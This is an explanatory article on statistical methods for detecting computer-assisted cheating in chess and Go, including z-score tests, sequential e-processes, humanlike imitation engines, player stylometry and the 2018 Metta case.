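Research on covert radio has found the same weakness. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) shows that when a jammer keeps changing the background noise, a sender can transmit hidden messages at a constant rate, instead of one that shrinks as the record grows. The observer can't solve this by measuring the noise at other times, because the noise may have been different then.

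In chess, an investigator could try to measure a player's honest match rate from closely supervised games. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take 10,000 moves, or about 400 games. By then the player may have improved or switched openings, and Turk and Polson warn that such changes can make innocent play look suspicious.

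## Occasional help: large gains, faint traces

A cheat who takes help once or twice a game can stay hidden for a long time, but this matters only if so little help is worth having. Keren measured its value with two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500. A third copy, at its maximum setting of 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Black had no help. Each average score comes from a million games, so its standard error is below 0.001.

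Keren tried three rules for when the helper should step in. Under the first, the helper steps in at random moves. Under the second, it steps in when its move would give White an expected score more than a fixed threshold above that of the moves White would probably play. The third also uses 100,000 stored games to estimate how much the helper could gain by waiting, and the helper steps in only if acting now looks at least about as good.

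| Most moves replaced per game | Random | Fixed threshold | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

Without help, White scored 0.515. One well-timed move added 0.19 to that score, while five random ones added 0.07 in total, so a well-timed move helped about 14 times as much as a random one. By the Elo formula, one well-timed move per game adds about 140 rating points, and two add about 255.

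Timing matters because a strong move helps only if the player would otherwise have played something worse. In most positions even a weak player's move is nearly as good as the best one, and in a game that is already won or lost a better move rarely changes the result, so help given at random usually makes little difference. A helper with only one move to give can't use it again later, so a modest gain early in the game may not be worth taking. None of Keren's rules ever triggered help in the first five moves. When the helper had three moves to give, it used all three in only 44% of games. In the others, it often used fewer because White was already winning.

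### Whether people would gain as much

Weakened engines are imperfect stand-ins for people. Stockfish lowers its strength by adding randomness to its choice among candidate moves, whereas people make mistakes because they are short of time or miscalculate. People are also worse at holding an advantage. In Lichess games between players rated 1500 to 1520, Keren found that when White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, people averaged 0.64 from there, while the engines averaged 0.81.

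Across all the cases Keren compared, the gap was about 0.08. Subtracting it gives a human with one well-timed move a score of 0.63, a gain of about 85 rating points instead of 140. This correction may be too small, because the gap widens as the advantage grows and well-timed help tends to produce large advantages.

Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports a higher estimate from Viswanathan Anand, who said that one yes-or-no answer per game, such as whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 rating points. Regan called the estimate reliable, but the article gives no data for it.

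Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested single-move advice on real people. They trained a model on 256 million Lichess positions to predict the moves of players at each rating and the results of their games. The model could recommend the move with the best expected result for a person who had to play the rest of the game alone. This move often differs from Stockfish's first choice, because Stockfish assumes perfect play afterward.

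Twenty people then played 600 games from positions where the model predicted that its move would beat both Stockfish's move and typical human play by at least 20 percentage points. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the model's move than after Stockfish's move or the one a person originally played. In the weakest group, the differences exceeded 35 points. Among players rated between 2000 and 2400, the model's move did no better than Stockfish's. One move can therefore change a human game a great deal, but the researchers had selected positions where they expected a large effect.

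The result also makes detection harder, because a weak player may gain most from a move that isn't the engine's first choice, and such a move doesn't raise the match rate. The same result may explain why one random engine move didn't help in Keren's games, since a strong move can lead to a position that a weak player can't handle.

Keren's helper has another advantage over a lone cheat, because it examines every position before deciding whether to step in. A player with a hidden phone has to guess which positions are worth checking. In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García gave one group of players three engine consultations per game. The players mainly used them in sharp positions, and some hoarded them. They generally found the engine's evaluation more useful than its suggested move, which confused them without the follow-up moves. They didn't feel the help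 gave them a sizable advantage, but all of them expected to use it much better after 200 or 300 games. The study had only 24 players in three groups, all rated between 2100 and 2500, and the article doesn't report this group's scores.

### The trace in the totals

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 moves by a player who matches the engine half the time without help. The standard deviation of the number of matches is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25}$, or 15.8. If each assisted move raises the chance of a match by 25 percentage points, it takes about 63 assisted moves to raise the expected z-score by 1. At 25 moves per game, that is an average of 1.6 assisted moves per game over 40 games.

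Each assisted move is easier to detect when a cheat takes help only where a person would rarely find the move. If help raises the chance of a match from 15% to 95%, about 20 assisted moves raise the z-score by 1, which makes each one about three times as easy to detect. But if well-timed moves are worth 14 times as much as random ones, as in Keren's games, the cheat still leaves far less evidence for each point gained.

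In a nine-round tournament with 225 moves, taking help on two such moves per game would raise the expected z-score by 1.9, or by 1.6 to 1.7 after Regan's correction for dependence. The player would reach 2.5, the lowest z-score that counts for much alongside other evidence, only about one time in five. If help worked equally well with Black, the player would gain nearly three points in the tournament by Keren's figures, or about two after the deduction for human play. Over a professional's year of 50 games and 1,500 decisions, the same habit would raise the expected z-score by about 3.5 after the correction, which is suspicious but well below 5. The 80-point figure is an assumption, because Keren didn't measure how often White would have found the helper's moves alone.

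Regan told Goldowsky that an isolated assisted move is "almost uncatchable" by his regular methods, and suggested two untested alternatives. One is to look at positions with about four equally good moves. If an honest player has a one in four chance of matching the engine in each, eleven matches out of eleven would happen by luck about once in 4.2 million tries, which is about as rare as a z-score of 5. But people tend to prefer the tied move that the engine lists first, as described earlier, so the true odds would be less extreme. A careful cheat also has no reason to ask for help when the four moves are equally good.

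For the other method, an arbiter would tell Regan how many moves in a game were suspect, and he would try to pick them out. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 2,300 chance of picking the right three moves out of 25. Regan stressed that investigators must identify the suspect moves by something other than their agreement with the engine. For example, an arbiter could use the times when a player left the hall, but not the brilliance of the moves.

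### Measuring when the good moves come

An overall match rate doesn't show which positions a player handled well. A player who finds the easy moves and misses the hard ones can have the same rate as one who does the reverse. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson try to recover this information by treating a game as a path.

Imagine a graph with the difficulty of each position, $c_t$, on the horizontal axis and the quality of the player's move, $q_t$, on the vertical axis. Joining the points in the order of play gives a path, which may form loops. The signed area, known to mathematicians as the Lévy area, is

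$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}\,q_t - c_t\,q_{t-1}\right)$$

Counterclockwise loops add to the area and clockwise loops subtract from it. If difficulty rises, quality rises one move later, difficulty falls, and then quality falls, the path goes counterclockwise around a square and the area is positive. If quality rises and falls at the same time as difficulty, the path runs back and forth along a line and encloses no area. The path also encloses no area if quality falls whenever difficulty rises, which is how Turk and Polson expect an honest player to behave. They expect a cheat to play an unusually good move just after a position becomes hard, which makes the area positive.

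Their test uses six such areas, one for each pair of four quantities: difficulty, quality, the running number of engine matches, and how far the game has progressed. It measures how far a game's six areas are from the average for honest games. In their simulations, using only the area between difficulty and quality hardly changed the results.

### Evidence that an investigator can check at any time

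One game provides little evidence, so the test has to combine many games. An investigator who recalculates a z-score after every game can't safely use a fixed threshold, because an honest player's score will eventually cross any such threshold given enough games.

Turk and Polson's running product, described earlier, solves this problem. It is an e-process, which behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against honest play. If the player is honest, the gambler's odds are fair or worse. The likelihood ratio is also an e-process. The ratio for constant help is multiplied by 1.5 after each match and 0.5 after each miss, and these factors average 1 for an honest player who matches half the time.

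The limit on false alarms is known as Ville's inequality. With $E_n$ for the gambler's wealth after $n$ games, it is

$$P\left(E_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 100. If the chance of ever reaching 100 is $q$, the gambler's average final wealth is at least $100q$. Bets that are no better than fair can't raise the average above the starting wealth of 1, so $q$ is at most 1%, no matter when the investigator decides to stop. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because someone who starts with 1 and tries to bankrupt the casino has little chance of succeeding.

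Turk and Polson find the share of honest games that are at least as unusual as the one they are testing. This share is the game's p-value, $p$, and they multiply the wealth by

$$f(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

A game with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 4.45, and an ordinary game with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. In one simulated match with heavy assistance, the wealth passed 100 at the tenth game. Two very unusual games had each multiplied it by 17.75, while the other eight together had cut it by almost half.

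Both large multipliers were 17.75, even though one game was much more unusual than the other. Turk and Polson had 800 honest games for comparison, so the smallest p-value they could assign was about one in 800. This capped the multiplier for any single game at 17.75, however unusual the game was.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to each player separately, so with a limit of 1%, an organizer who monitored 100,000 honest players could still accuse up to 1,000 of them. Turk and Polson argue that their method needs no correction for testing many players, because averaging all the players' wealth gives another valid e-process. But one player's wealth would have to reach ten million to raise the average of 100,000 players to 100 by itself, so averaging effectively corrects for the number of players. At the average growth rate in their simulation of heavy assistance, reaching ten million would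 take about 51 games, compared with 15 to reach 100.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as honest play. *Betting on Bets* (2026) requires an e-process to satisfy the limit under every probability distribution its hypothesis allows. Turk and Polson's version satisfies it for a single estimated pattern of honest play, so an honest player who differs from that pattern doesn't have the same protection.

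### What the simulations found

Turk and Polson tested their method only on simulated games. It flagged none of 400 honest players over 60 games. In their simulations of selective assistance, the assisted moves came just after the hardest positions. The table compares those results with what a simple count of engine matches would achieve over the same 40 games of 40 moves, at the same 1% false-positive rate. The figures for the simple count assume that help raises the chance of a match from a known honest rate of 50% to 75%.

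| Assisted moves per game | Caught by Turk and Polson's test | Caught by counting matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost none | 57% |
| 8 | 15% | 95% |
| 12 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 100% | nearly 100% |

The comparison somewhat favors counting, because it assumes independent moves and a single check after the last game. But even with Regan's correction for dependence, counting would catch more than 40% of the cheats who took help on five moves per game. Neither method would catch many of the cheats in Keren's experiment. With two assisted moves per game, counting would catch only about 9%, unless each assisted move raised the chance of a match by much more than 25 percentage points.

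The order of moves is more useful for catching a cheat whose totals look like an honest player's. In the rearranged games described earlier, for example, half of the detections came by the 19th game.

They also tested a combined detector that uses the totals and the areas. The next table gives the chance that a cheater's game gets a more suspicious score than an honest player's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

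| Type of cheat | Totals | Areas | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Best moves shifted to hard positions | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

Combining the totals and the areas makes sense because each detects a kind of cheating that the other misses, but the figures are less convincing. Turk and Polson describe the first cheat as taking only a little help on each move, yet the totals identified it perfectly from one game. In the running example, even help that raised the match rate by 25 points on all 40 moves would give only about 0.99. For the second cheat, the areas scored 0.75 in their earlier experiment and 0.949 here, and they don't explain the difference.

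### The assumed delay

The study's main weakness is that its simulated cheats play their engine-quality moves one turn after a position becomes hard. A real cheat who consults an engine in a hard position would normally play the engine's move in that same position. Quality would then rise at the same time as difficulty, and the two terms in the formula for the area between them would cancel out on average. That area supplies nearly all of the test's signal, and it would be about zero for this cheat, as it is for an honest player.

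The rearranged games have a similar problem. Turk and Polson say they moved the best moves to the hardest positions, which should also produce an average area near zero, but they report that it rose from 0.03 to 0.18. They argue mathematically that the area is largest when the best moves come just after the hardest positions, so the simulation probably put them there.

Honest players could also show the delay. Someone who thinks for a long time in a sharp position may work out the next few moves, then play them accurately as the position gets simpler. This would produce a positive area without any help. The simulated honest players can't plan ahead like this, because the quality of each move depends only on the current position and random noise.

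For the same reason, the low false-positive rates don't show how often the test would wrongly flag real players. Turk and Polson adjusted their simulated honest players to match the published accuracy of Carlsen and of Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated about 145 points lower. The test flagged about one in 300 of the first group and none of the second. It also flagged none of 400 simulated runs at Nakamura's level, each as long as the streak Kramnik had questioned. These simulations reproduced the players' average accuracy but didn't use their actual games. Turk and Polson acknowledge that all their data are synthetic and suggest testing the method on real games with assisted moves added.

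### The comparison with Regan's test

Turk and Polson correctly say that Regan's z-score accounts for the difficulty of each position but then adds everything up, losing track of which positions the player got right. Suppose honest players match the engine 90% of the time in an easy position and 20% of the time in a hard one. The expected number of matches is 1.1. A player who matches only in the easy position and one who matches only in the hard position each have one match, so they get the same z-score.

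But Regan's model distinguishes between these players. It gives the first result a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8$, or 72%, and the second a probability of $0.1 \times 0.2$, or 2%. The information disappears only when the z-score reduces the record to a total. An investigator could keep this information by calculating a likelihood ratio from Regan's probabilities, without using the order of the moves.

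Regan's method also allows for narrower tests. *Littlewood's Law* explains that his program can calculate an expected number of matches and a standard deviation for any selected set of moves. An investigator could therefore test the hard positions alone, as in the earlier example. A cheat who shifted good moves from easy positions to hard ones would stand out on such a test. Turk and Polson didn't compare their method with this one.

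The study's version of Regan's test is also poorly calibrated. Honest players should have an average z-score of 0, but the simulated Carlsen averages −1.05 and the simulated Liang −0.79. The simulations therefore can't show how well Regan's actual test performs, though this doesn't affect the rearranged games, which are designed to have the same scores as the honest games.

Turk and Polson suggest using Regan's model to generate honest games as the comparison for their own test. This would account for the difficulty of each position and remove the need for hundreds of games known to be honest. But Regan's model treats moves as independent, so the generated games would lack the plans that link one human move to the next. A test based on the order of moves could then flag ordinary planning as help from an engine.

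## Programs that imitate human choices and errors

The tests described so far depend on an assisted player finding moves that an honest player would usually miss. An imitation model is a program trained to imitate people's choices, including their errors, so a player who uses one may not leave that kind of evidence. Researchers build these models mainly as training partners and teaching tools.

Training starts with millions of positions from human games. For each position, the model receives the board and the player's rating, and assigns a probability to every legal move. Training then adjusts the model to make the moves that people actually played more probable. If a player rated $r$ chose move $m_t$ in position $x_t$, the quantity to minimize is

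$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(m_t \mid x_t, r)$$

The best move doesn't appear in this formula. If players rated 1500 usually fall into a certain trap, a model that predicts this mistake gets a lower $L$ than one that predicts the correct move. Regan's human-choice model has two or three parameters and uses only the engine's values, whereas an imitation model has millions of parameters and takes the whole board as input.

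The current models descend from Maia, which McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They used the neural network design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but trained Maia on games between people on Lichess. They trained nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each version was best at predicting the moves of players near its own rating, with peak accuracy rising from 50.8% for the 1100 version to 52.9% for the 1900 version.

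Maia, a chess program that predicts human moves, chooses a move without looking ahead. Adding a small search through future moves lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Random errors and learned errors

A simpler way to get human-level play is to weaken a strong engine, but limiting Stockfish's search did not make its mistakes more human. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to searching between 1 and 15 moves deep. These versions predicted only 33% to 41% of human moves, and the strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak players.

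Stockfish's strength setting adds randomness to its choice of move. Suppose a player could lose a pawn in one position through a natural-looking capture that fails four moves later, and in another by giving the pawn away. Randomness based on the engine's evaluations treats these mistakes alike, but people make the first much more often. Maia can learn this difference from the human games it is trained on. In tests by McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, it predicted people's serious mistakes better than the other engines did, although all the programs predicted good moves more accurately than mistakes.

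Regan's basic model can't distinguish between these two mistakes either. A program that picked its moves at random using that model's probabilities would get ordinary z-scores while making mistakes a person would find bizarre. To catch it, an investigator would need a model that accounts for how tempting each mistake looks.

### Accuracy since Maia

The table compares several models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes. The test leaves out the opening moves and positions after a player's clock falls below 30 seconds.

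| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate versions with one model, trained on 169 million games. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), it sorts ratings into 11 categories and uses both players' categories. GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model from OpenAI that is not known to have been trained specifically for chess.

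*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program built like a language model, with moves in place of words. Allie imitates people's thinking times and resignations as well as their moves. Its predicted thinking times correlated with people's actual times at 0.70. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on. Telemetry that records only the time per move may therefore not be enough to expose such a program.

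Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. They found that accuracy in predicting moves levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players, probably because those players are inconsistent. If players of the same rating split evenly between two moves, even a perfect model can predict only half of their choices. The largest gains over earlier models came at high ratings, where Maia-3 was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than the previous best model without search.

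For the strongest players, Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that some search helps after all. His program, Matilda, takes up to 16 likely moves from a smaller version of Maia-3, has Stockfish evaluate them, and learns how far human choices follow those evaluations. He tested it on Lichess players rated 2500 and above:

| Rating | Maia-3 | Matilda, with player's style |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
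| 2700–2800 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Over 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Carlson had to remove many accounts before he could run this test. Declared bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 59% to 77% of the unfiltered data for ratings of 2900 to 3000, and 76% to 98% above 3000. A model trained on the unfiltered data would learn "human" play mostly from programs, so engine moves would look normal to an investigator who used it. Filtering removes only the accounts that Lichess has identified, and it left just 105 players in the top group.

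To pass as human, a program must also do more than predict the most likely move. It has to play each move, including unlikely ones, about as often as people would. *UniMaia* (2026) separates how often a model's first choice is correct from how much probability the model gives to the move the person played. Suppose a model gives its first choice an average probability of 55%, and people do play that choice 55% of the time. If a program always played the first choice, then for an investigator with the same model, each move would multiply the odds that a program was playing by an average factor of at least 1/0.55, or 1.8. The odds would grow by a factor of 3.5 million within about 25 moves, roughly one game.

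### Whether people can tell

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) asked 24 players to judge whether their opponents were human. Each played two games against each of four opponents: a person, a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, a weakened Stockfish, and Stockfish at full strength. All the opponents took about ten seconds per move, so players couldn't use timing to tell them apart. The players usually recognized full-strength Stockfish as an engine, but often mistook Maia for a person. They were relatively likely to call the weakened Stockfish's moves "strange".

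This supports the distinction between learned and random errors, but it is a weak test of concealment. The participants had an average Lichess rating of about 1560 and judged each opponent after a single game. One person played all the human games, so some judgments may reflect that person's style.

In a separate trial on Lichess, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Maia and four versions of Allie. One player wrote that Allie made human mistakes, unlike the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish's lowest level. Others complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses when only one move was reasonable. Zhang and colleagues note that all the players knew they were facing a bot, which could have influenced both the praise and the complaints. Neither study tested whether a statistical detector could do better with hundreds of games.

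### Recognizing one player

An investigator can also check whether an account's moves resemble its owner's past play. Identifying people from their decisions is called behavioral stylometry, after the practice of identifying authors by their writing style.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, further trained a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 players, using at least 20,000 games per player. Each personal model predicted its player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version of Maia. To identify an unknown player, the researchers ran all 400 models on the player's games and picked the one that correctly predicted the most moves. With 100 games, this method was right 98% of the time.

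Players' mistakes were especially distinctive. Using only moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers identified 98.9% of players, slightly more than with all moves. A method that used only how much value each move lost was right at most 1.4% of the time, because players of similar strength make different mistakes of similar size.

Training a separate model for every player takes a lot of computation. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a single network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for games by the same player. They averaged the lists from many games to make a profile of each player, and identified an unknown player by finding the closest known profile. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues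 (2025) combined the two approaches by using one shared model and a short list of numbers for each player's style. The table shows how these methods performed.

| Method | Candidates | Games | Moves used | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal models | 400 | 100 | All | 98% |
| Personal models | 400 | 10 | All | 86% |
| Personal models | 400 | 100 | After each side's first 15 | 55% |
| Game profiles | 2,844 | 100 | All | 98% |
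| Game profiles | 2,844 | 100 | From move 15 | 86% |
| Game profiles | 41,184 | 100 | From move 15 | 54% |
| Game profiles, top players | 2,157 | 100 | From move 15 | 31% |
| Shared model with style numbers | 47,864 | 100 | All | 94% |

Much of this success comes from openings. A simple method that used only each player's first five moves identified 93% of the 2,844 players. Openings help identify honest players, but they are easy to change. When the researchers split a person's games by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets were as far apart on average as sets from different people. An honest player who takes up a new opening could therefore look like someone else.

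Top players, who compete for the largest prizes, are much harder to identify. The model behind the 31% result had trained only on amateurs, which probably explains part of the drop. But personal models of grandmasters also didn't produce the usual gains, and in Carlson's tests, including a player's style raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points for players rated over 3000 in blitz.

Identifying which player on a list made the moves is also different from testing for cheating, where an investigator needs to know whether the account's owner made them. A site that flagged every account whose games looked more like another player's would face the base-rate problem described earlier. At the 86% accuracy achieved without the opening moves, and with one player in 50 cheating, it would flag about seven innocent players for every cheater, even if it caught all of the cheaters. A usable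 test would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more cheaters.

### Playing like a human, but not like oneself

Suppose a player rated 1500 copies moves from a humanlike program that plays at a strength of 2000. The moves look human because people rated 2000 often play this way, but they no longer reflect the player's own choices and mistakes.

Regan's test can still detect the jump in strength. If the match rate rises 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points, the player would match the engine about 8 percentage points more often than a 1500 player should. By the earlier formula, a test with a threshold of 5 and 90% power requires about 1,540 moves, or 62 games, before correction for dependence. On a website, however, the player's rating would probably approach 2000 well before then, and the play would appear normal in a test based on the current rating.

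The investigator therefore needs to compare the account's recent games with its earlier ones. This would show a sudden jump in strength and a change in style. The change in style would remain visible even after the account's rating had risen to match its new strength. The comparison doesn't work for a new account or one that has used the same program from the start.

The same technology could also imitate the account's owner. McIlroy-Young and colleagues acknowledge that their personal models could help people evade cheating detection. Omi and colleagues found that mixing a weaker player's style numbers with a stronger player's produced a simulated player of intermediate strength. A program could therefore, in principle, keep much of a person's style while playing somewhat better, though there is a limit to how well it could hide the improvement.

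### The price of an advantage

Let $g$ be the increase in a player's expected score per game because of the help, against the same opponents. A game's score lies between 0 and 1, so the expected score can rise by at most the total variation distance between assisted and honest play. This distance, $TV$, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kinds of play give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the KL divergence $D$, the average evidence per game:

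$$g \;\le\; TV \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \ge 2g^2$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. A player who gains 0.2 points per game must therefore leave at least 0.08 nats of evidence per game, however the program chooses its moves. Multiplying the odds of guilt by 3.5 million takes 15.1 nats. An ideal detector would need at most about 190 games on average to reach this, if the games are independent.

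| Gain per game | Rating gain from an even score | Minimum evidence per game | Games needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35 | 0.005 nats | 3,010 |
| 0.10 | 70 | 0.020 nats | 750 |
| 0.20 | 147 | 0.080 nats | 190 |
| 0.30 | 241 | 0.180 nats | 84 |

Halving the advantage cuts the minimum evidence to a quarter, so modest cheating can go undetected for a long time. In Keren's experiment, one well-timed engine move per game raised the average score by 0.19. The bound for that gain is about 210 games, even though the moves would provide very little evidence.

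Almost all of this minimum evidence can come from the results alone, because a program that disguises how it wins still makes the player win more often. If a player would win half of all games without help but wins 70% with it, and there are no draws, the wins and losses provide 0.082 nats of evidence per game.

Honest improvement has the same effect on results as outside help. An ideal detector therefore has to be given exactly how the player would perform today without help, as well as how the player performs with it. A student who gains 147 rating points over a summer of study would score 0.2 points more per game against the same opponents, and a detector that relied on last spring's rating would count this as evidence of cheating. Style might help to distinguish study from cheating, but study can change a player's style too.

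Not knowing which program the player used is a smaller problem. Suppose an investigator has exact models of 1,000 possible programs, including the right one. Averaging the likelihood ratios for all 1,000 reduces the evidence by at most a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats, compared with using the right model alone. At 0.08 nats per game, recovering that loss takes at most about 86 more games. In practice, investigators have only approximate models of the programs and of the honest player, and errors in the honest model build up over a long record, as described earlier.

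A program that copied its owner perfectly, at the owner's own strength, would give no advantage and could play every game on the account without leaving any trace in the moves or results. Current models do not imitate people that well. For example, Maia-3's training left out moves made after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model that takes the clock into account predicts human moves 1.3 percentage points more accurately than Maia-3 overall, and 4.9 points more accurately in severe time trouble. An investigator with the better model might therefore recognize a Maia-3 imitation by how it plays when time is short. Slow games are also harder to imitate, because most of the available online games are fast.

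## What the method needs, tested on other games

Apart from the engine, little in Regan's human-choice model is specific to chess. Regan and Haworth therefore argued in 2011 that it should transfer to other settings where the options "have well-defined utilities" but are too complex for people to judge exactly. They also guessed that players of other games, like chess players, would care less about small differences in value when one side is far ahead.

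*Fitting Methods for Inferring Selection Probabilities from Hindsight Utility Values* (Regan and Biswas, 2013) gives two examples: an exam candidate choosing among answers worth different amounts of partial credit, and a trader choosing among investments valued by what they would have earned by some later date. The trader is harder to judge than a chess player, because chess players can see everything that determines a move's value, while the best investment may have depended on news that had not yet come out. A trader who keeps picking the best investment may have inside information rather than a better program.

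Regan and Biswas tested only chess, and explained why it suited them. Game records are public, the players are really competing, they have similar training, ratings measure their skill, and a neutral engine values the moves. Together with the calculations in earlier sections, this suggests five requirements for any field that wants to borrow the test:

1. Many comparable decisions. The expected z-score grows only with the square root of their number, and an investigator can't add up decisions measured on different scales.
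2. A judge stronger than the suspect. A weaker judge may count a move as a mistake because it doesn't understand it.
3. A human-choice model calibrated by skill. Without one, an investigator can't separate a strong honest player from a weak one with help, or an easy decision from a hard one.
4. Baseline data known to be unaided. If the data include cheats, cheating looks normal. If they are out of date, honest improvement looks like cheating.
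5. A known identity behind the record. The investigator needs the person's rating and past results, and has to know that one person made all the decisions.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, but a later version of AlphaGo, called AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about six points in 10,000 games against it.

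Go games also contain many decisions. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that games between professionals lasted 216 moves on average, or 108 per player. A chess game provides about 25 usable moves.

The first well-known accusation in European Go came before investigators had good tools. In the 2017–18 season of the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league, the Israeli team protested Carlo Metta of Italy's win over Reem Ben David. Both were strong amateurs ranked 4 dan. Pandanet's *Decision* (2018), dated March 25, ruled that Metta had used a program called Leela. The referee forfeited all of Metta's games in the league that season and banned him from that championship and the next.

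The argument that followed was mostly about one number, the 98% of Metta's moves that were among Leela's top three choices. In *Decision*, a thread on a Go forum, Uberdude compared this figure with others he had calculated from 50 moves by each player. He counted a move only if Leela's estimate of the winning chances was within five percentage points of the estimate for Leela's first choice.

| Metta's opponent | Top three: Metta / opponent | First choice: Metta / opponent |
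|---|---|---|
| Ben David | 98% / 80% | 72% / 54% |
| Kulkov | 86% / 80% | 62% / 68% |
| Bajenaru | 78% / 74% | 60% / 50% |

If an honest player of Metta's strength plays one of Leela's top three moves 80% of the time, the chance of doing so on at least 49 of 50 moves is one in 5,200. At 86%, Metta's rate against Kulkov, it is one in 206, and at 90% it is one in 30. Nobody knew which rate to use, because nobody had measured how often honest 4 dan players play one of those moves. BlindGroup, another member of the forum, thought measuring it could take from a few hundred to a few thousand games.

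The result also depends on the choice of measure. Metta matched Leela's first choice on 36 of the 50 moves. His 61% average in the other two games predicts 30.5 matches, so the z-score is only 1.6. This doesn't clear him, since a cheat could play Leela's second or third choice on purpose. But an accuser who can choose between two measures after seeing both results has two chances to find something suspicious.

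The game was also not a random sample. A participant in the 2018 thread *Decision* noted that simple probabilities don't apply to a game that someone picked because it resembled Leela's play.

The version of Leela used was also fairly weak, about as strong as Europe's best players, according to *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, an essay by a Go teacher. An engine of that strength can still help show that someone copied it, since copying produces matches whether or not the moves are good, but it is much less useful for showing that someone played better than a human could.

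Italy appealed, and the appeals commission reversed the ruling on May 18. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the commission accepted that the referee had acted in good faith but found that the appeal had exposed weaknesses in the analysis. It said that outside help in an internet game was "hard if not impossible" to prove with the tools available, and advised the European Go Federation to have players record themselves on camera.

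The teacher's essay reports that cameras stopped almost all cheating at important online tournaments during the pandemic, though a determined cheat could easily have evaded them. The teacher also ran an online school with an unrated league and no prizes, and estimates that about half the students there used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so chronically. With a base rate of one in ten, even a flag at a z-score of 2.5 could give odds of guilt of up to 18 to 1.

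### Counting lost points

Early Go engines estimated only the probability of winning, which is an awkward measure of error. A one-point mistake might lower it by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 near the end. KataGo, a free engine that came later, also predicts the final score. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, used this to define the effect of a move,

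$$\delta = \mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}}$$

where $\mu$ is the player's predicted lead in points. A one-point mistake has an effect of −1 whenever it happens.

They applied the measure to four online games. In one that appeared honest, both players lost about 0.65 points per move. In another, where they suspected both players of using an engine, the averages were 0.25 and 0.20. In a third, a suspected cheat playing a professional lost only 0.16 points per move up to move 61, then became careless about points once the probability of winning reached 98%. Many engines do this because they maximize the chance of winning rather than the margin, but people also play safe when they are well ahead, which weakens this as evidence of engine use.

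Nobody confirmed who had cheated in these games, so the games can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. A professional player judged the games partly by comparing the moves with KataGo's, so the verdicts aren't independent of the measure either. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also used their tools in a real tournament and caught a player, who confessed, but they still doubt that automated detection will ever be feasible, because of false positives.

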